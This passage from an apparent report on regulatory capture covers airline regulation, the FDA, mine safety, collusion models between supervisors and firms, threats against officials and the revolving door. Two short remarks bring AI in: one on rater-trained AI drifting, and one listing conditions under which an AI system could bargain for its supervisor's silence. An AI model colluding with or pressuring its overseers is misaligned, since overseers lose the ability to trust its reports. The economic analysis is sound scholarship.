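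Large firms also gain if they are the first to treat a disease. Carpenter assumes that patients press the regulator for new drugs only while they have no treatment that works. If a disease has 1,000 sufferers and the first drug cures 60 per cent of them, it helps 600 people. A later drug that cures 90 per cent can help only 360 of the remaining 400, so the regulator has less reason to hurry, even though the later drug is better. To support his assumption about patients, Carpenter cites AIDS activists, who besieged the FDA while it was reviewing the drug ddI but protested about the price of AZT at the New York Stock Exchange. The example fits this assumption awkwardly, because AZT was already on sale when the activists demanded ddI.

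Carpenter's model doesn't rule out capture at the FDA, and he allows that political influence could add to these advantages. But the model suggests how researchers might tell the explanations apart. If familiarity explains why large firms do better, the benefit of size should shrink or disappear among firms that have made the same number of earlier applications. This test is imperfect, because a firm that has submitted fifty drugs has also spent years getting to know the agency's staff. The advantage of being first offers a better test. In Carpenter's model, that advantage depends on how well patients have organised, whereas capture theory suggests looking at how well producers have organised.

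### Influence that nobody planned

The model is a good reason to require evidence of intent, but that requirement excludes some influence that matters. Regulators may come to share an industry's outlook through long contact with it, even if no firm planned this. Carpenter and Moss would call that capture only if the firms had deliberately worked for it and the public was worse off. Wallach points out that not all of their contributors kept to this definition. James Kwak, who wrote the chapter on this kind of influence, thought it important even where it fell outside the definition. Yackee inferred capture without giving an explicit account of the public interest.

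People also disagree about what the public interest is. Coglianese observes that the political left sees capture in weak laws, while the right sees it in strict laws that burden small firms. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) drew on 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents to argue that those who lose a policy dispute are more willing to call the process captured. Wallach fears that the accusation replaces argument, because accusers no longer have to explain what is wrong with the policy and can dismiss its defenders as tools of the industry. Requiring accusers to say explicitly what they think the public interest is won't settle such disputes, but it makes them discuss the policy.

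Carpenter and Moss reply that a strict standard is justified despite its drawbacks because false diagnoses are far more common than missed ones. False diagnoses can also do more damage. In the example above, failing to notice weak capture leaves the public 40 worse off than it could be, while mistaking weak capture for strong could lead a government to abolish a regulation worth 60. But much of the evidence for over-diagnosis comes from studies of agencies that somebody had already accused. Such studies can reveal false accusations but not how many industries hid their influence so well that nobody accused them.

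A regulated party may also change its overseer without trying to. Suppose restaurant owners complain whenever they think an inspector has graded them unfairly, and the health department moves inspectors who attract many complaints to other work. Strict inspectors attract more complaints, so after ten years most of those who remain are lenient, and more diners fall ill. The owners' complaints have shifted enforcement in their favour, but this is not capture under the Carpenter and Moss definition, because each owner wanted only a fair grade and none set out to weaken the department. Training an AI system on its raters' approval might produce a similar unplanned drift.

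The department could fix the problem by no longer judging inspectors on complaints, whether or not the owners had planned it. The owners' intent would matter more afterwards, because only those who had wanted lenient inspectors all along, rather than fair grades, would look for another way to get them.

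## How often regulators have been captured

Nobody has counted captured agencies systematically, so the evidence consists of studies of individual agencies and decisions. The best-known studies are of the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which controlled fares and routes for flights between American states for four decades. Carpenter and Moss think the CAB comes closer than any other American agency to meeting their standard of proof for capture.

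### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The airlines wanted to be regulated in the 1930s, when many small, financially shaky carriers were competing for passengers and government airmail contracts. According to Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, the industry succeeded in getting a protective system of regulation from Congress in the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. One airline executive told Congress that year that the carriers wanted protection from "destructive competition", according to a history from the Cato Institute. A 1934 law had concentrated on maximum rates and excess profits. The 1938 Act also gave the regulator power over minimum fares, and attention shifted to whether the airlines were earning enough. But the Act was passed partly because the government also wanted a strong airline industry for national defence.

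The Act let existing airlines keep their routes, and the board never admitted another national airline and refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service. Passenger traffic grew by at least 14 per cent a year between 1938 and 1977, more than a hundredfold in total, yet mergers reduced the sixteen original national airlines to eleven. An airline that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. In 1958, 23 of the hundred largest routes were effectively monopolies and another 57 had only two significant competitors. For several years the board did not respond to established airlines' applications for new routes, although the law required it to act "as speedily as possible". The transportation secretary, Brock Adams, complained to senators about this moratorium in *Statement of Brock Adams, Secretary, United States Department of Transportation* (1977).

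The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so its critics could compare its fares with those of airlines it didn't regulate. Senator Edward Kennedy gave examples at a forum published as *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977). The 456-mile flight from San Diego to San Francisco cost $32, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $56, twice as much per mile. From Dallas to San Antonio, the regulated fare was $41 and the unregulated fare was between $15 and $25. Borenstein and Rose also cite a 1972 study by Keeler, who estimated that regulated fares in 1968 were between 20 and nearly 100 per cent above the long-run cost of a competitive service.

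Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, objected that airlines flying within one state served no food, but he put the cost of food at about $4, which explains little of the difference. More of it is explained by the number of passengers on each plane. Kennedy said that Pacific Southwest, a Californian airline, put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60 per cent of them, while American put 121 seats in the same aircraft and filled 55 per cent. Pacific Southwest therefore carried about 95 passengers per flight and American about 67. If the two flights cost the same to operate, Pacific Southwest's cost per passenger was 30 per cent lower.

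High fares did not make the regulated airlines rich. John Robson, who chaired the board from 1975 to 1977, told the forum that the industry had earned the 12 per cent return the board allowed only once in 25 years. Airlines competed by offering more flights and better meals instead of cutting prices, and Peltzman thought this kind of spending could use up the profits from regulation. When the board raised fares to restore profits, airlines added still more flights, and by the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full. Some of the money went to employees, and most estimates that Borenstein and Rose cite suggest that regulation raised airline wages by 10 to 15 per cent. Regulated trucking companies, by contrast, kept excess profits of around 15 per cent of revenue.

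Edwin Colodny, the president of Allegheny Airlines, complained that the board had been "niggardly" about fare increases. His complaint suggests that the airlines didn't dictate everything the board did. It doesn't show that the board was independent, since an airline can want both higher fares and protection from new competitors.

### The hearings of 1975 and the end of the board

In early 1975 Kennedy's Senate subcommittee began hearings on the board. It heard 72 witnesses over ten days and sent long questionnaires to the airlines and the board, according to *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation* (Kennedy, 1976). Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, blamed the board's wide discretion and said that regulatory agencies "have generally been influenced heavily by the people they were supposed to regulate". His statement was an informed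 opinion about agencies in general, but it did not link any airline to any decision.

Newspaper reports from 1975 came closer to describing deliberate action by the industry. Schiller (2020), in *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation*, cites reports that two airlines were accused of making illegal gifts. Two officials supported a claim by the board's late enforcement chief that its chairman had cut off inquiries into politics, although board officials disagreed about what had happened. In June the New York Times reported on a draft Senate study which found that the board had broken rules on the airlines' behalf. Schiller thinks the draft almost certainly came from Stephen Breyer, who worked for Kennedy and had been cultivating the reporter for months. The hearings were both an inquiry and part of a campaign for reform, so their findings need independent support. Even if every report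 was accurate, nobody has shown that political gifts bought the board's refusal to admit new airlines.

The board then began to dismantle its own system. Under Robson it approved discount fares in 1976, and under the economist Alfred Kahn, who became chairman in 1977, it went much further. It also recommended that Congress change the law. Most of the major airlines and the industry's unions opposed reform, but they did not stay united. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out the board's powers over fares and routes and provided for its abolition by 1985. A separate agency continued to regulate safety.

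The lawyer Michael Levine, whose research on Californian fares had helped the case for reform, thought these events counted against the theory of capture. Levine (1981) points out in *Revisionism Revised?* that theories in which industries control their regulators don't predict that a regulator will free its industry's customers. He suggests that Congress and the agencies may try to serve the public but sometimes believe what private interests tell them, and that their mistakes tend to be exposed and corrected. His account fits the events of 1975 to 1978 better than it fits the previous thirty-seven years. If Congress was correcting a mistake, it took forty years, and it had evidence from California for at least the last thirteen.

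The board's defenders also had an explanation other than capture. They said that profits on busy routes paid for flights to small towns, which would make the high fares a hidden tax that benefited rural passengers. Kennedy replied that his investigators had examined several airlines' accounts and found no significant subsidy of this kind. Borenstein and Rose do think the board used profitable routes to reward airlines for serving unprofitable ones. But the board also let airlines leave small towns easily. Adams counted about 180 places that airlines had abandoned in 15 years, so protecting rural passengers can explain only part of what the board did.

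The cost to the public is harder to establish than the fare comparisons suggest. Just before deregulation the board had adopted a formula that set fares according to distance and industry costs, and the government has kept it up to date. Borenstein and Rose calculate that actual fares in 2011 were about 26 per cent below the formula's, which implies a gain to passengers of some $31 billion that year. But the formula assumes that planes are 55 per cent full, and in 2011 they were 83 per cent full. That spreads the cost of each flight over 1.51 times as many passengers. If 80 per cent of the cost stays the same however many people are on board, the cost per passenger falls to

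0.2 + 0.8/1.51 = 0.73

of what it was. A formula adjusted for fuller planes would therefore give fares 27 per cent lower, and the whole gain to passengers would disappear. This adjustment is probably too generous to the board, because its policies were one reason why planes had been so empty. It also takes no account of any other savings that airlines made because they had to compete.

The board's control of fares and entry probably left passengers worse off than they would have been without it, which is the effect that defines strong capture. The evidence that airlines were responsible is good for the 1938 Act, which they sought, but much weaker for the board's decisions over the next forty years. The Act required the board to promote and develop civil aviation, and officials who believed in orderly growth could have kept new airlines out without pressure from existing ones.

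### Accusations that later research weakened

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies that stations could use. Later writers commonly blamed the quiet influence of established broadcasters, who would have faced more competition on a wider band. For Carpenter and Moss's collection, David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record and found no evidence that the broadcasters had tried to exert improper influence. The broadcasters had little need to, because every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the decision to keep costs down and protect the quality of existing broadcasts.

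Such wide agreement is good evidence that nobody turned the commission away from what the public wanted. But it doesn't prove that the decision was right, since the people who might have run or enjoyed additional stations were not yet a group to consult. The accusation of capture seems to have developed from a 1959 article by the economist Ronald Coase, who thought broadcast regulation was badly designed but did not call it captured.

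The Minerals Management Service also seems to have done what many voters wanted. After the 2010 Gulf oil spill, a columnist in the Wall Street Journal wrote that it had "operated as a rubber stamp for BP". Carrigan agreed that the industry had influenced the agency, but he found that legislators had also pushed it in that direction and given it aims that might conflict. His study also found public support for new drilling. The public may have underestimated the risks, but anyone who blames capture would still have to separate the companies' influence from the voters'.

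In coal mining, the important outside influence seems to have been partly political. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer analysed how the Mine Safety and Health Administration responded to mining accidents. As Moss and Carpenter summarise the results, the agency's political appointees measurably affected what it did, beyond the industry's influence. Enforcement also depended on public attention to mine safety. If mine owners had fully controlled the agency, a change of leadership or a rise in public concern should have made little difference.

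These findings don't rule out indirect capture. Mine owners can support a presidential candidate who is likely to appoint lenient officials, and researchers studying enforcement would then attribute to the appointees an effect that the owners helped cause. Gordon and Hafer's evidence is therefore stronger against permanent control of the agency than against influence over the politicians who run it. It fits weak capture that varies from one administration to the next.

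Critics have accused the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of both entry-barrier and corrosive capture. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas reported in 1990 that FDA regulation, like other safety rules, was harder on small firms. In 1987, he and Ann Bartel had argued that workplace safety and environmental regulation fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in the South. They called this predation rather than an accidental result of well-meant rules, because they thought the agencies had enforced the rules unevenly and Congress had shown no interest in fixing the problem.

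Carpenter and Moss object that Bartel and Thomas inferred a purpose from a statistical association. Any rule with a fixed cost of compliance is harder on small firms, whoever wrote it. Carpenter's model offers another explanation that doesn't require capture, which is that the FDA knows established companies better. Carpenter worries more that drug companies will weaken the agency's rules, but he and Moss conclude that capture there is far from complete. Their conclusion isn't independent, since Carpenter developed the model and also edited the collection. Still, nobody seems to have produced evidence of more than weak capture at the FDA.

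### Public comments on proposed rules

Studies of single agencies can't show whether business usually gets its way, so some researchers look at rulemaking instead. An American agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and then issues a final version. Researchers can compare what businesses and other groups asked for with what the agency changed. Susan Webb Yackee's work on the Department of Transportation is an example of this research.

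Counting the requests that an agency grants can overstate the influence of business, because some requests only correct technical errors. Suppose that an agency grants 60 of 100 requests from businesses and 30 of 100 from consumer groups, so that business seems to have twice the influence. If half of the business requests only correct technical errors, and the agency grants 45 of those 50, then it has granted 15 of the other 50, or 30 per cent, which is the same as the consumer groups' rate. Businesses often know the technical details of a rule better than anyone else, so researchers have to separate such corrections from requests that the two sides dispute.

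Comments can also make business look less influential than it is. If an industry persuades officials to drop a strict requirement before they publish the proposal, it has no reason to ask for the change later, so the comments won't show its success. Researchers can also disagree about what a careful count shows. Wallach thought Yackee had inferred capture at the Department of Transportation, but Carpenter and Moss list her chapter among those suggesting that people diagnose capture too often. They count the department among the agencies where checks on industry kept capture far from complete.

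### Why nobody can give an overall rate

Researchers have criticized the evidence on capture for decades. Posner wrote in 1974 that research on capture had not been systematic. In a 2006 review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó still found that evidence on its causes and consequences was "scarce". Moss and Carpenter thought in 2014 that this was still broadly true, though less so each year. Some older findings have not held up, such as Stigler and Friedland's conclusion that regulation had not lowered electricity prices.

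The rate of capture is hard to estimate, partly because investigators tend to study an agency after something has gone wrong. Suppose that 20 out of 200 agencies are captured, and that disasters strike half of the captured agencies and a tenth of the others. Investigators who study every agency that has had a disaster will look at 10 that are captured and 18 that are not. Even if they judge each case correctly, they will find capture in 36 per cent of them, although the true rate across all agencies is 10 per cent. If they treat a disaster as proof of capture, they will find capture in all 28.

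The studies that cast doubt on capture have a selection problem too, because Moss, Decker and Carrigan chose accusations that were already famous. Carpenter and Moss also expected from the start that weak capture would be common and strong capture would not. They say so openly, and report that their contributors' findings partly confirm it. Wallach adds that their book also has a political purpose, which is to give intellectual weight to the idea that special interests corrupt policymaking. None of this makes the individual studies wrong, but their cases do not come from a representative sample of agencies.

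Researchers would also have to decide what to count. The Minerals Management Service could count as one captured agency, a few corrupt offices or several thousand decisions, an unknown number of which improperly favoured the companies. Researchers would then have to judge what the public interest required in each case. The airline figures show how difficult that is. Estimates of the benefit of deregulation range from $31 billion a year to a small loss, depending on how full researchers assume the planes would have been.

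Successful resistance to capture leaves little evidence for researchers to find. An inspector who ignores a hint from a mine manager may never mention it, and a company that expects a strict regulator may not try to influence it at all. Moss and Carpenter think many agencies have defences that work unnoticed, including court review, press attention and the requirement to invite public comments. That is plausible, but an agency that shows no sign of capture may have resisted pressure, never faced any, or been influenced by an industry that hid it well.

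### How severe capture has been

Moss and Carpenter estimate that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all of them, are weakly captured, while strong capture is much less common. They think strong capture is less common because credible evidence of it is hard to find. This is a weak argument given their standard of proof. If even the CAB doesn't clearly meet that standard, very few agencies would, however common strong capture was. The same standard also counts against their claim that weak capture is widespread, because hardly anyone has shown, for an ordinary agency, that its industry deliberately caused a measurable shift away from the public interest.

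Some narrower conclusions are better supported. Capture can end: the CAB reversed its policy within a few years of getting new leaders, and mine inspectors responded to changes in their leadership. Capture also varies between agencies, and the best evidence of serious harm comes from those that controlled prices and entry in a single industry. The CAB kept fares high for decades, and the Interstate Commerce Commission gave truckers large excess profits under a law that the railroads had helped to draft. At the agencies responsible for drugs and mines, researchers have found influence but no comparable harm.

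If corrosive capture has largely replaced this older kind, as Moss and Carpenter believe, the damage from capture is now harder to measure. Californian fares showed what air travel cost without the board, but there is rarely a similar comparison for a safety rule that an agency has failed to enforce. If a mine goes ten years without an explosion, it is hard to tell whether that was due to strict inspection or luck.

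## Collusion between a supervisor and the firm it supervises

A mine inspector's report of no danger looks the same whether the inspector found none or found some and kept quiet in return for a favour. The economist Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that coalitions between supervisors and the people they supervise can greatly reduce both the effort supervisors make and the information that passes up an organisation. Laffont and Tirole (1988) applied the idea to regulated firms in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991. They separated legislators from agency officials, whom Stigler had treated as a single seller of regulation, and asked how the legislature can stop the agency from siding with the firm.

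### Proof that a supervisor can hide

In their model, Congress is the principal and pays a firm to produce something the public needs. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run. Congress sees only what the firm spends, so it can't tell a firm with cheap technology from one whose managers have worked hard to save money. The agency is the supervisor. It has the time and expertise to investigate the firm, and then it reports to Congress.

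Suppose that, without special effort by its managers, a low-cost firm would spend 800 on the job and a high-cost firm 1,000. Managers can cut spending by x, but they would want x²/400 for the effort. The best cut is 200, because each dollar saved beyond that takes more than a dollar's worth of effort. Congress would therefore want a high-cost firm to cut its spending to 800, and would pay it another 100 for the effort.

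A low-cost firm can spend 800 without making any effort. If it poses as a high-cost firm, it collects the extra 100 for nothing. Congress can persuade it to admit its low costs, and to cut them further, only by leaving it at least as well off. The firm therefore makes 100 more than it would if Congress knew its true costs, which economists call an information rent.

The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs, which it can hide but can't invent. If the supervisor proves that costs are low, Congress pays the firm only for its spending and effort, and the firm earns no rent. If the supervisor reports that it found nothing, Congress has to leave the rent in place. A low-cost firm would therefore spend up to 100 to get the supervisor to hide the proof. A high-cost firm has no reason to pay, since it earns no rent either way.

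An agreement to hide evidence in return for a reward is called a side contract. Hidden rewards usually lose some of their value on the way, because both sides risk prosecution and an official who gets an expensive dinner might have preferred the money. Suppose that only 60 per cent of what the firm spends reaches the supervisor as something of value. The firm's best offer is then worth

0.6 × 100 = 60

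to the supervisor, and Congress can prevent the deal by paying at least 60 for proof of low costs. In general, the reward must be at least the firm's rent multiplied by the share of a hidden payment that gets through.

Congress still saves 40, since it pays a reward of 60 to avoid a rent of 100. But if hidden payments reached the supervisor in full, the reward would have to be 100, and proof of low costs would save Congress nothing. Measures that make bribery more awkward, such as limits on gifts, can therefore make honest supervision cheaper even if they never catch anyone. If they cut the share that reaches the supervisor to 30 per cent, a reward of 30 would be enough.

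A firm may also pay the supervisor not to investigate at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. Suppose an investigation costs the supervisor 10 and has an even chance of proving that a low-cost firm has low costs. The firm then expects an investigation to cost it 50, so it can offer the supervisor something worth 30 not to investigate. If the reward for proof is 60, the supervisor expects to gain 30 from investigating, or 20 after the cost of the work, and does better to accept the offer. The reward has to rise to 80 to match the firm's offer. The extra 20 shrinks as investigations become cheaper or more likely to succeed, which fits the paper's finding that the principal can sometimes ignore this kind of collusion.

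### What it costs to prevent a side contract

In Laffont and Tirole's basic model, no supervisor takes a bribe. Congress prevents it by openly paying the supervisor as much to report truthfully as the firm would secretly pay to suppress the report, and less money is wasted in an open payment. A researcher who looked for suppressed reports would therefore find none. The possibility of collusion still leaves the public worse off, because Congress has to pay the reward and changes the regulation to keep it small. Laffont and Tirole call actual attempts at capture the "tip of the iceberg" because the rules that exist to prevent collusion may matter more.

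The main change is to reduce what the firm has at stake. Congress can do this by asking a high-cost firm to cut its costs by less, so that a low-cost firm gains less from pretending to have high costs.

| Saving required of a high-cost firm | Low-cost firm's rent | Reward needed for proof | Net saving lost if the firm's costs are high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 160 | 64 | 38.4 | 4 |
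| 100 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If Congress asks for a saving of 160 instead of 200, it gives up only 4 when the firm's costs are high, and it cuts the rent by 36 when they are low. Congress would ask for a somewhat smaller saving even with an honest supervisor, to pay less rent, but the risk of collusion is a reason to reduce it further. The last row amounts to a cost-plus contract, under which the government repays whatever the firm spends and the firm has no reason to economise. Laffont and Tirole don't expect Congress to go that far, but they predict contracts somewhat closer to cost-plus than it would otherwise choose. The firm loses too, because its rent is smaller than it would be if it couldn't bribe anyone.

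Congress could instead refuse to deal with a high-cost firm. A low-cost firm would then gain nothing by pretending to have high costs, so it would earn no rent and there would be nothing to hide. But the public would go without the product whenever the firm's costs were high, which is hardly an option for electricity or water.

The prediction about weak incentives would be hard to test, since Congress also weakens incentives when it trusts its supervisor. Many governments can't use the other remedy, a reward for damaging evidence, because they can't pay officials according to what they report. Where no reward is possible, Congress has to rely on smaller stakes, costlier bribes and officials' reluctance to hide what they find.

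Bribes can occur in the model, and even do some good, when nobody can prove the truth to Congress. Suppose a railroad serves two groups of customers, and the railroad and its customers know which group is cheaper to serve but can't prove it. The more expensive group could pay the railroad to lie so that it gets the lower price. If the difference in cost is small, Congress does best to set one price for everybody, which removes the reason to lie. But if little is lost when customers pay the railroad, Congress may do better to let the cheaper group pay it to tell the truth.

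### Groups that gain when Congress knows less

Stigler thought a group's political power depended on how much it had to gain and how easily it could organise. Laffont and Tirole add that this power also depends on what the group wants. In their model, the supervisor can help a group only by hiding information from Congress, so only groups that gain when Congress knows less have a reason to pay it.

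Suppose a factory's pollution rises with its output, and the supervisor can prove that the factory's costs are high. Congress will order more output if it sees the proof. Otherwise, it will hold output down to limit the rent it would have to leave to a low-cost factory. Residents who want less pollution therefore have a reason to pay the supervisor to hide the proof. The factory's customers want more output, so they have no reason to pay for the supervisor's silence, however rich or well organised they are.

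The residents' power does not come from their being environmentalists. If the factory could reduce pollution with new equipment and leave its output unchanged, residents would want Congress to know how cheaply it could do so, and they would have no more power in the model than the customers.

In Becker's theory, groups with opposing interests limit what each can take, but Laffont and Tirole found that pressure from a firm and pressure from its critics can add up. Congress orders more output when it hasn't seen the proof, so that output depends less on whether it has and the residents have less reason to pay for silence. It also asks a high-cost factory for larger savings, which raises the rent of a low-cost one. Better-organised residents therefore make the factory richer, as long as the public can't do without its product.

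This result depends on treating outside groups only as parties that might pay the agency to stay silent. Environmental and consumer groups also investigate companies and publicise what they find. Laffont and Tirole concede that stronger consumer groups might improve regulation if they provide information and check on the agency.

A larger limitation is the model's assumption that Congress serves the public. Laffont and Tirole call this an oversimplification, because interest groups also influence legislators. Their model can explain why a railroad would pay the Interstate Commerce Commission to hide evidence, but not how railroad representatives came to help draft the 1935 trucking law.

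### Why a public job offer is easier to trust than a secret bribe

Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm and the supervisor keep their agreement, although no court would enforce it. Once the supervisor has reported finding nothing, the firm can save money by not paying. If the firm pays first, the supervisor can keep the money and report the evidence anyway. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows how a firm can get around this problem by hiring former regulators.

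In the model, the firm stays in business indefinitely and deals with a succession of experts, each of whom checks one product for the agency and then looks for another job. If the product is dangerous, the expert finds proof and can sometimes hide it. Later experts can see whom the firm hires and roughly what it pays them, so they know whether leniency has been rewarded. If the firm ever fails to reward it, they stop hiding evidence. The firm therefore has a reason to keep its word, as long as the approvals it would lose are worth more than the extra salary.

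Suppose that approval is worth 100 to the firm, that half of all products are dangerous, and that experts can hide the proof in half of those cases. Suppose also that the firm values next period's profits at 80 per cent of this period's. A quarter of all products are then dangerous with proof that experts can hide, and another quarter are dangerous with proof they can't hide. By De Chiara and Schwarz's formula, the most the firm can credibly promise above the market salary is

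(0.8 × 0.25 × 100) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.25) = 25.

The firm has to pay this to every expert who reports nothing, including those who had nothing to hide. A less patient firm, which valued next period's profits at only 40 per cent of their face value, could promise about 11.

A secret bribe can't build trust in this way, because the next expert can read the last one's report but can't see whether the firm paid. The firm therefore loses nothing by breaking its promise, and experts know it. Hiring is also easier to defend in court, because the firm can say that it wanted the expert's skills. The two sides may not even need to discuss the arrangement. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that a military officer who is too strict with contractors might lose the chance of a second career.

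Bribery does happen, and De Chiara and Schwarz allow for it when something other than reputation holds the parties to their agreement. A firm can also use bribes to build its reputation if the authorities ignore them. It might then want an official to be seen driving a car too expensive for an official's salary.

### Banning only the experts who found nothing

The simplest way to stop a firm from rewarding leniency with jobs is to ban all former experts from working in the industry. De Chiara and Schwarz propose banning only those who reported no evidence of danger. A job can't be a reward for silence if the expert reported danger.

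To compare the options, suppose that a dangerous product does harm worth 150, that the trouble or guilt of hiding the proof is as bad for an expert as losing 5, and that each expert's knowledge is worth 10 to the industry. A bonus of 20 for proof of danger would then be enough to counter the firm's promise of 25, because an expert who reports the proof also avoids the loss of 5. Suppose also that raising money through taxes wastes 30 per cent of the amount raised.

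| Policy | Average value per product to the firm, the experts and the public |
|---|---|
| No ban or bonus, and experts hide proof when they can | 46.25 |
| Ban on all former experts | 50 |
| Ban on experts who reported no danger | 55 |
| No ban, and a bonus of 20 for proof of danger | 57 |

The last three policies all keep dangerous products off the market. The blanket ban wastes all of the experts' knowledge, the conditional ban wastes half of it, and the bonus wastes some tax money. The bonus does best in this example, but if an expert's knowledge were worth only 4, the conditional ban would beat it by 52 to 51. The conditional ban beats the blanket ban whatever that knowledge is worth, and it is the best choice here if the government can't pay bonuses.

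The ban has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Experts who found nothing because the product was safe lose their chance of a job in the industry. An expert who could fabricate evidence might use it to blackmail the firm, so firms need the right to have other experts review the evidence. A firm that badly wants to hire its expert may take less care over safety so that the expert has something to report. But the ban also gives experts a reason to search harder.

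The ban also works only if reports are clearly favourable or unfavourable. De Chiara and Schwarz doubt that it would work for prosecutors, because nobody can easily tell whether a fine was harsh or lenient. They suggest it for patent examiners and for members of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. A rule of this type already bars American procurement officials temporarily from accepting pay from a contractor to whom they have awarded a contract above a certain value. Whether such rules are worthwhile depends partly on how often job prospects make regulators lenient, and the evidence on that is mixed.

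### Capture by threat

Officials who refuse bribes and job offers may still give in to threats. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models interest groups that can harass policymakers. Policymakers in the model always choose good policies when there are no such groups, because they want to be re-elected, but honest and able leaders sometimes choose bad policies when these groups are present. Di Tella told ProMarket about good people he had known in government who took no money and still couldn't deliver good regulation. They had to consider how smear campaigns or long lawsuits would harm them and their families, and their parties often left them to deal with that harm alone.

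*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) shows that a threat also reduces the bribe a firm needs to offer. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead", refers to the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials. In the earlier example, the supervisor gave up a reward of 60 by hiding the proof, so the firm had to offer something worth 60. If the firm can also threaten harm worth 20, an offer worth 40 is enough, and Congress would have to raise the reward to 80 to keep the supervisor honest. A threat of harm worth more than the reward would silence the supervisor without any payment.

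Threats can take little effort because a group has to carry them out only when somebody refuses. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two were dead and 222 had resigned.

Regulators are more likely to face lawsuits than violence. During Argentina's financial crisis in 2002, banks could easily take legal action against the officials who regulated them. Mario Blejer, the central bank's president, asked for legal immunity, partly because the central bank was having trouble attracting good directors, and resigned when Congress rejected the proposal. Immunity also protects corrupt officials from honest courts, so Dal Bó and colleagues expect it to reduce corruption only where the courts are weak.

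Dal Bó and Di Tella consider other protections. The public can make harassment harder, make public office more rewarding, or ignore press reports about politicians' private lives. Ignoring those reports would make smear campaigns less effective, but voters might also miss something they ought to know.

Threats raise the same problem of trust as bribes. Once an official has refused, punishing that official uses the group's resources and doesn't change the decision. In the 2003 model, officials believe the threat by assumption. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, explain why they might. A group that will face more officials has a reason to punish the first one who refuses, because the others will see it.

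Suppose that when the group punishes an official, the group loses 10 and the official loses 40. The officials are all open to persuasion, but they suspect that the group may be one that always punishes refusal. If the group has one more official to face, it will certainly punish a refusal as long as the officials think there is at least a 25 per cent chance that it is that kind of group. With two more officials to face, 5 per cent is enough, and with three more, 1 per cent. A group can therefore make its threats believable even if the officials think it would almost certainly rather not carry them out.

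### What any such bargain needs

A company or an AI system can bargain for its supervisor's silence only if four conditions hold. First, the supervisor must have evidence it can hide. If a second inspector would find the same records, or the law requires the firm to publish them, the supervisor's silence is worth little.

The regulated party must also have something the supervisor wants or fears. Besides bribes, Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, personal friendships, freedom from public criticism, and help from elected officials with influence over the agency. An official about to retire may not care about a job offer but may still fear a lawsuit.

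The firm needs a way to deliver a reward or punishment to the supervisor, and the share lost in delivery matters as much as the amount the firm can afford. A firm willing to spend 100 on the supervisor's silence can't outbid a reward of 60 for reporting if less than 60 per cent of its money reaches the supervisor.

Finally, each side needs a reason to trust the other. Publicity can provide one, as when firms openly hire former regulators or punish regulators who refuse to collude. The railroads also publicly supported the Interstate Commerce Commission at the 1950 Senate hearings, so any commissioner could see that they stood by the agency.

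## The revolving door between regulators and industry

Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of people in top jobs at 12,869 companies. More than half of the companies had someone in a top job who had worked for a US federal executive agency. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, hiring former officials lets a firm prove to serving officials that it rewards leniency. A firm may also hire them because they were good at their work, or because they know whom to call at the agency. People call all three kinds of hiring the "revolving door", although each affects regulation differently.

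### What each explanation predicts

An official who hopes to work for a firm may go easy on it. If so, we would expect the firm to get better treatment than its competitors before it hires the official, especially when it is recruiting. We would also expect some of the official's decisions in the firm's favour to be bad ones.

Alternatively, an official may work harder to impress future employers. A law firm that defends banks wants lawyers who know the rules, and a government lawyer can show that knowledge by winning large penalties. If so, officials who later leave should be stricter than those who stay. They would also gain from complicated rules, because firms would pay more for someone who understands them.

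If firms hire officials for their contacts, the officials needn't behave differently while in office. The firm should benefit after it hires them, and the benefit should fade as their former colleagues leave the agency.

The same official can be strict overall and lenient toward a future employer. Suppose a government lawyer handles 100 cases in which colleagues would win an average of $100,000 each. The lawyer wins $110,000 in each of 95 cases, but only $60,000 in each of the five that involve a future employer. The lawyer's average is $107,500, so a researcher who compares the lawyer with colleagues will find strictness, while one who compares the five cases with the other 95 will find leniency.

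### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years to work for the law firms that file applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications within each technical field more or less at random, so examiners couldn't simply pick easy cases from firms they liked.

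Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. About 63 of every 100 applications in the data ended in a patent. On one set of estimates, examiners who later left for a law firm would grant about 67 of 100 applications if they came from an ordinary firm and about 79 if the same applications came from their future employer. Examiners also let future employers keep broader patents. They usually make applicants narrow their claims by adding qualifying words, about 65 to the shortest claim, but they required about 12 to 14 fewer from firms that later hired them.

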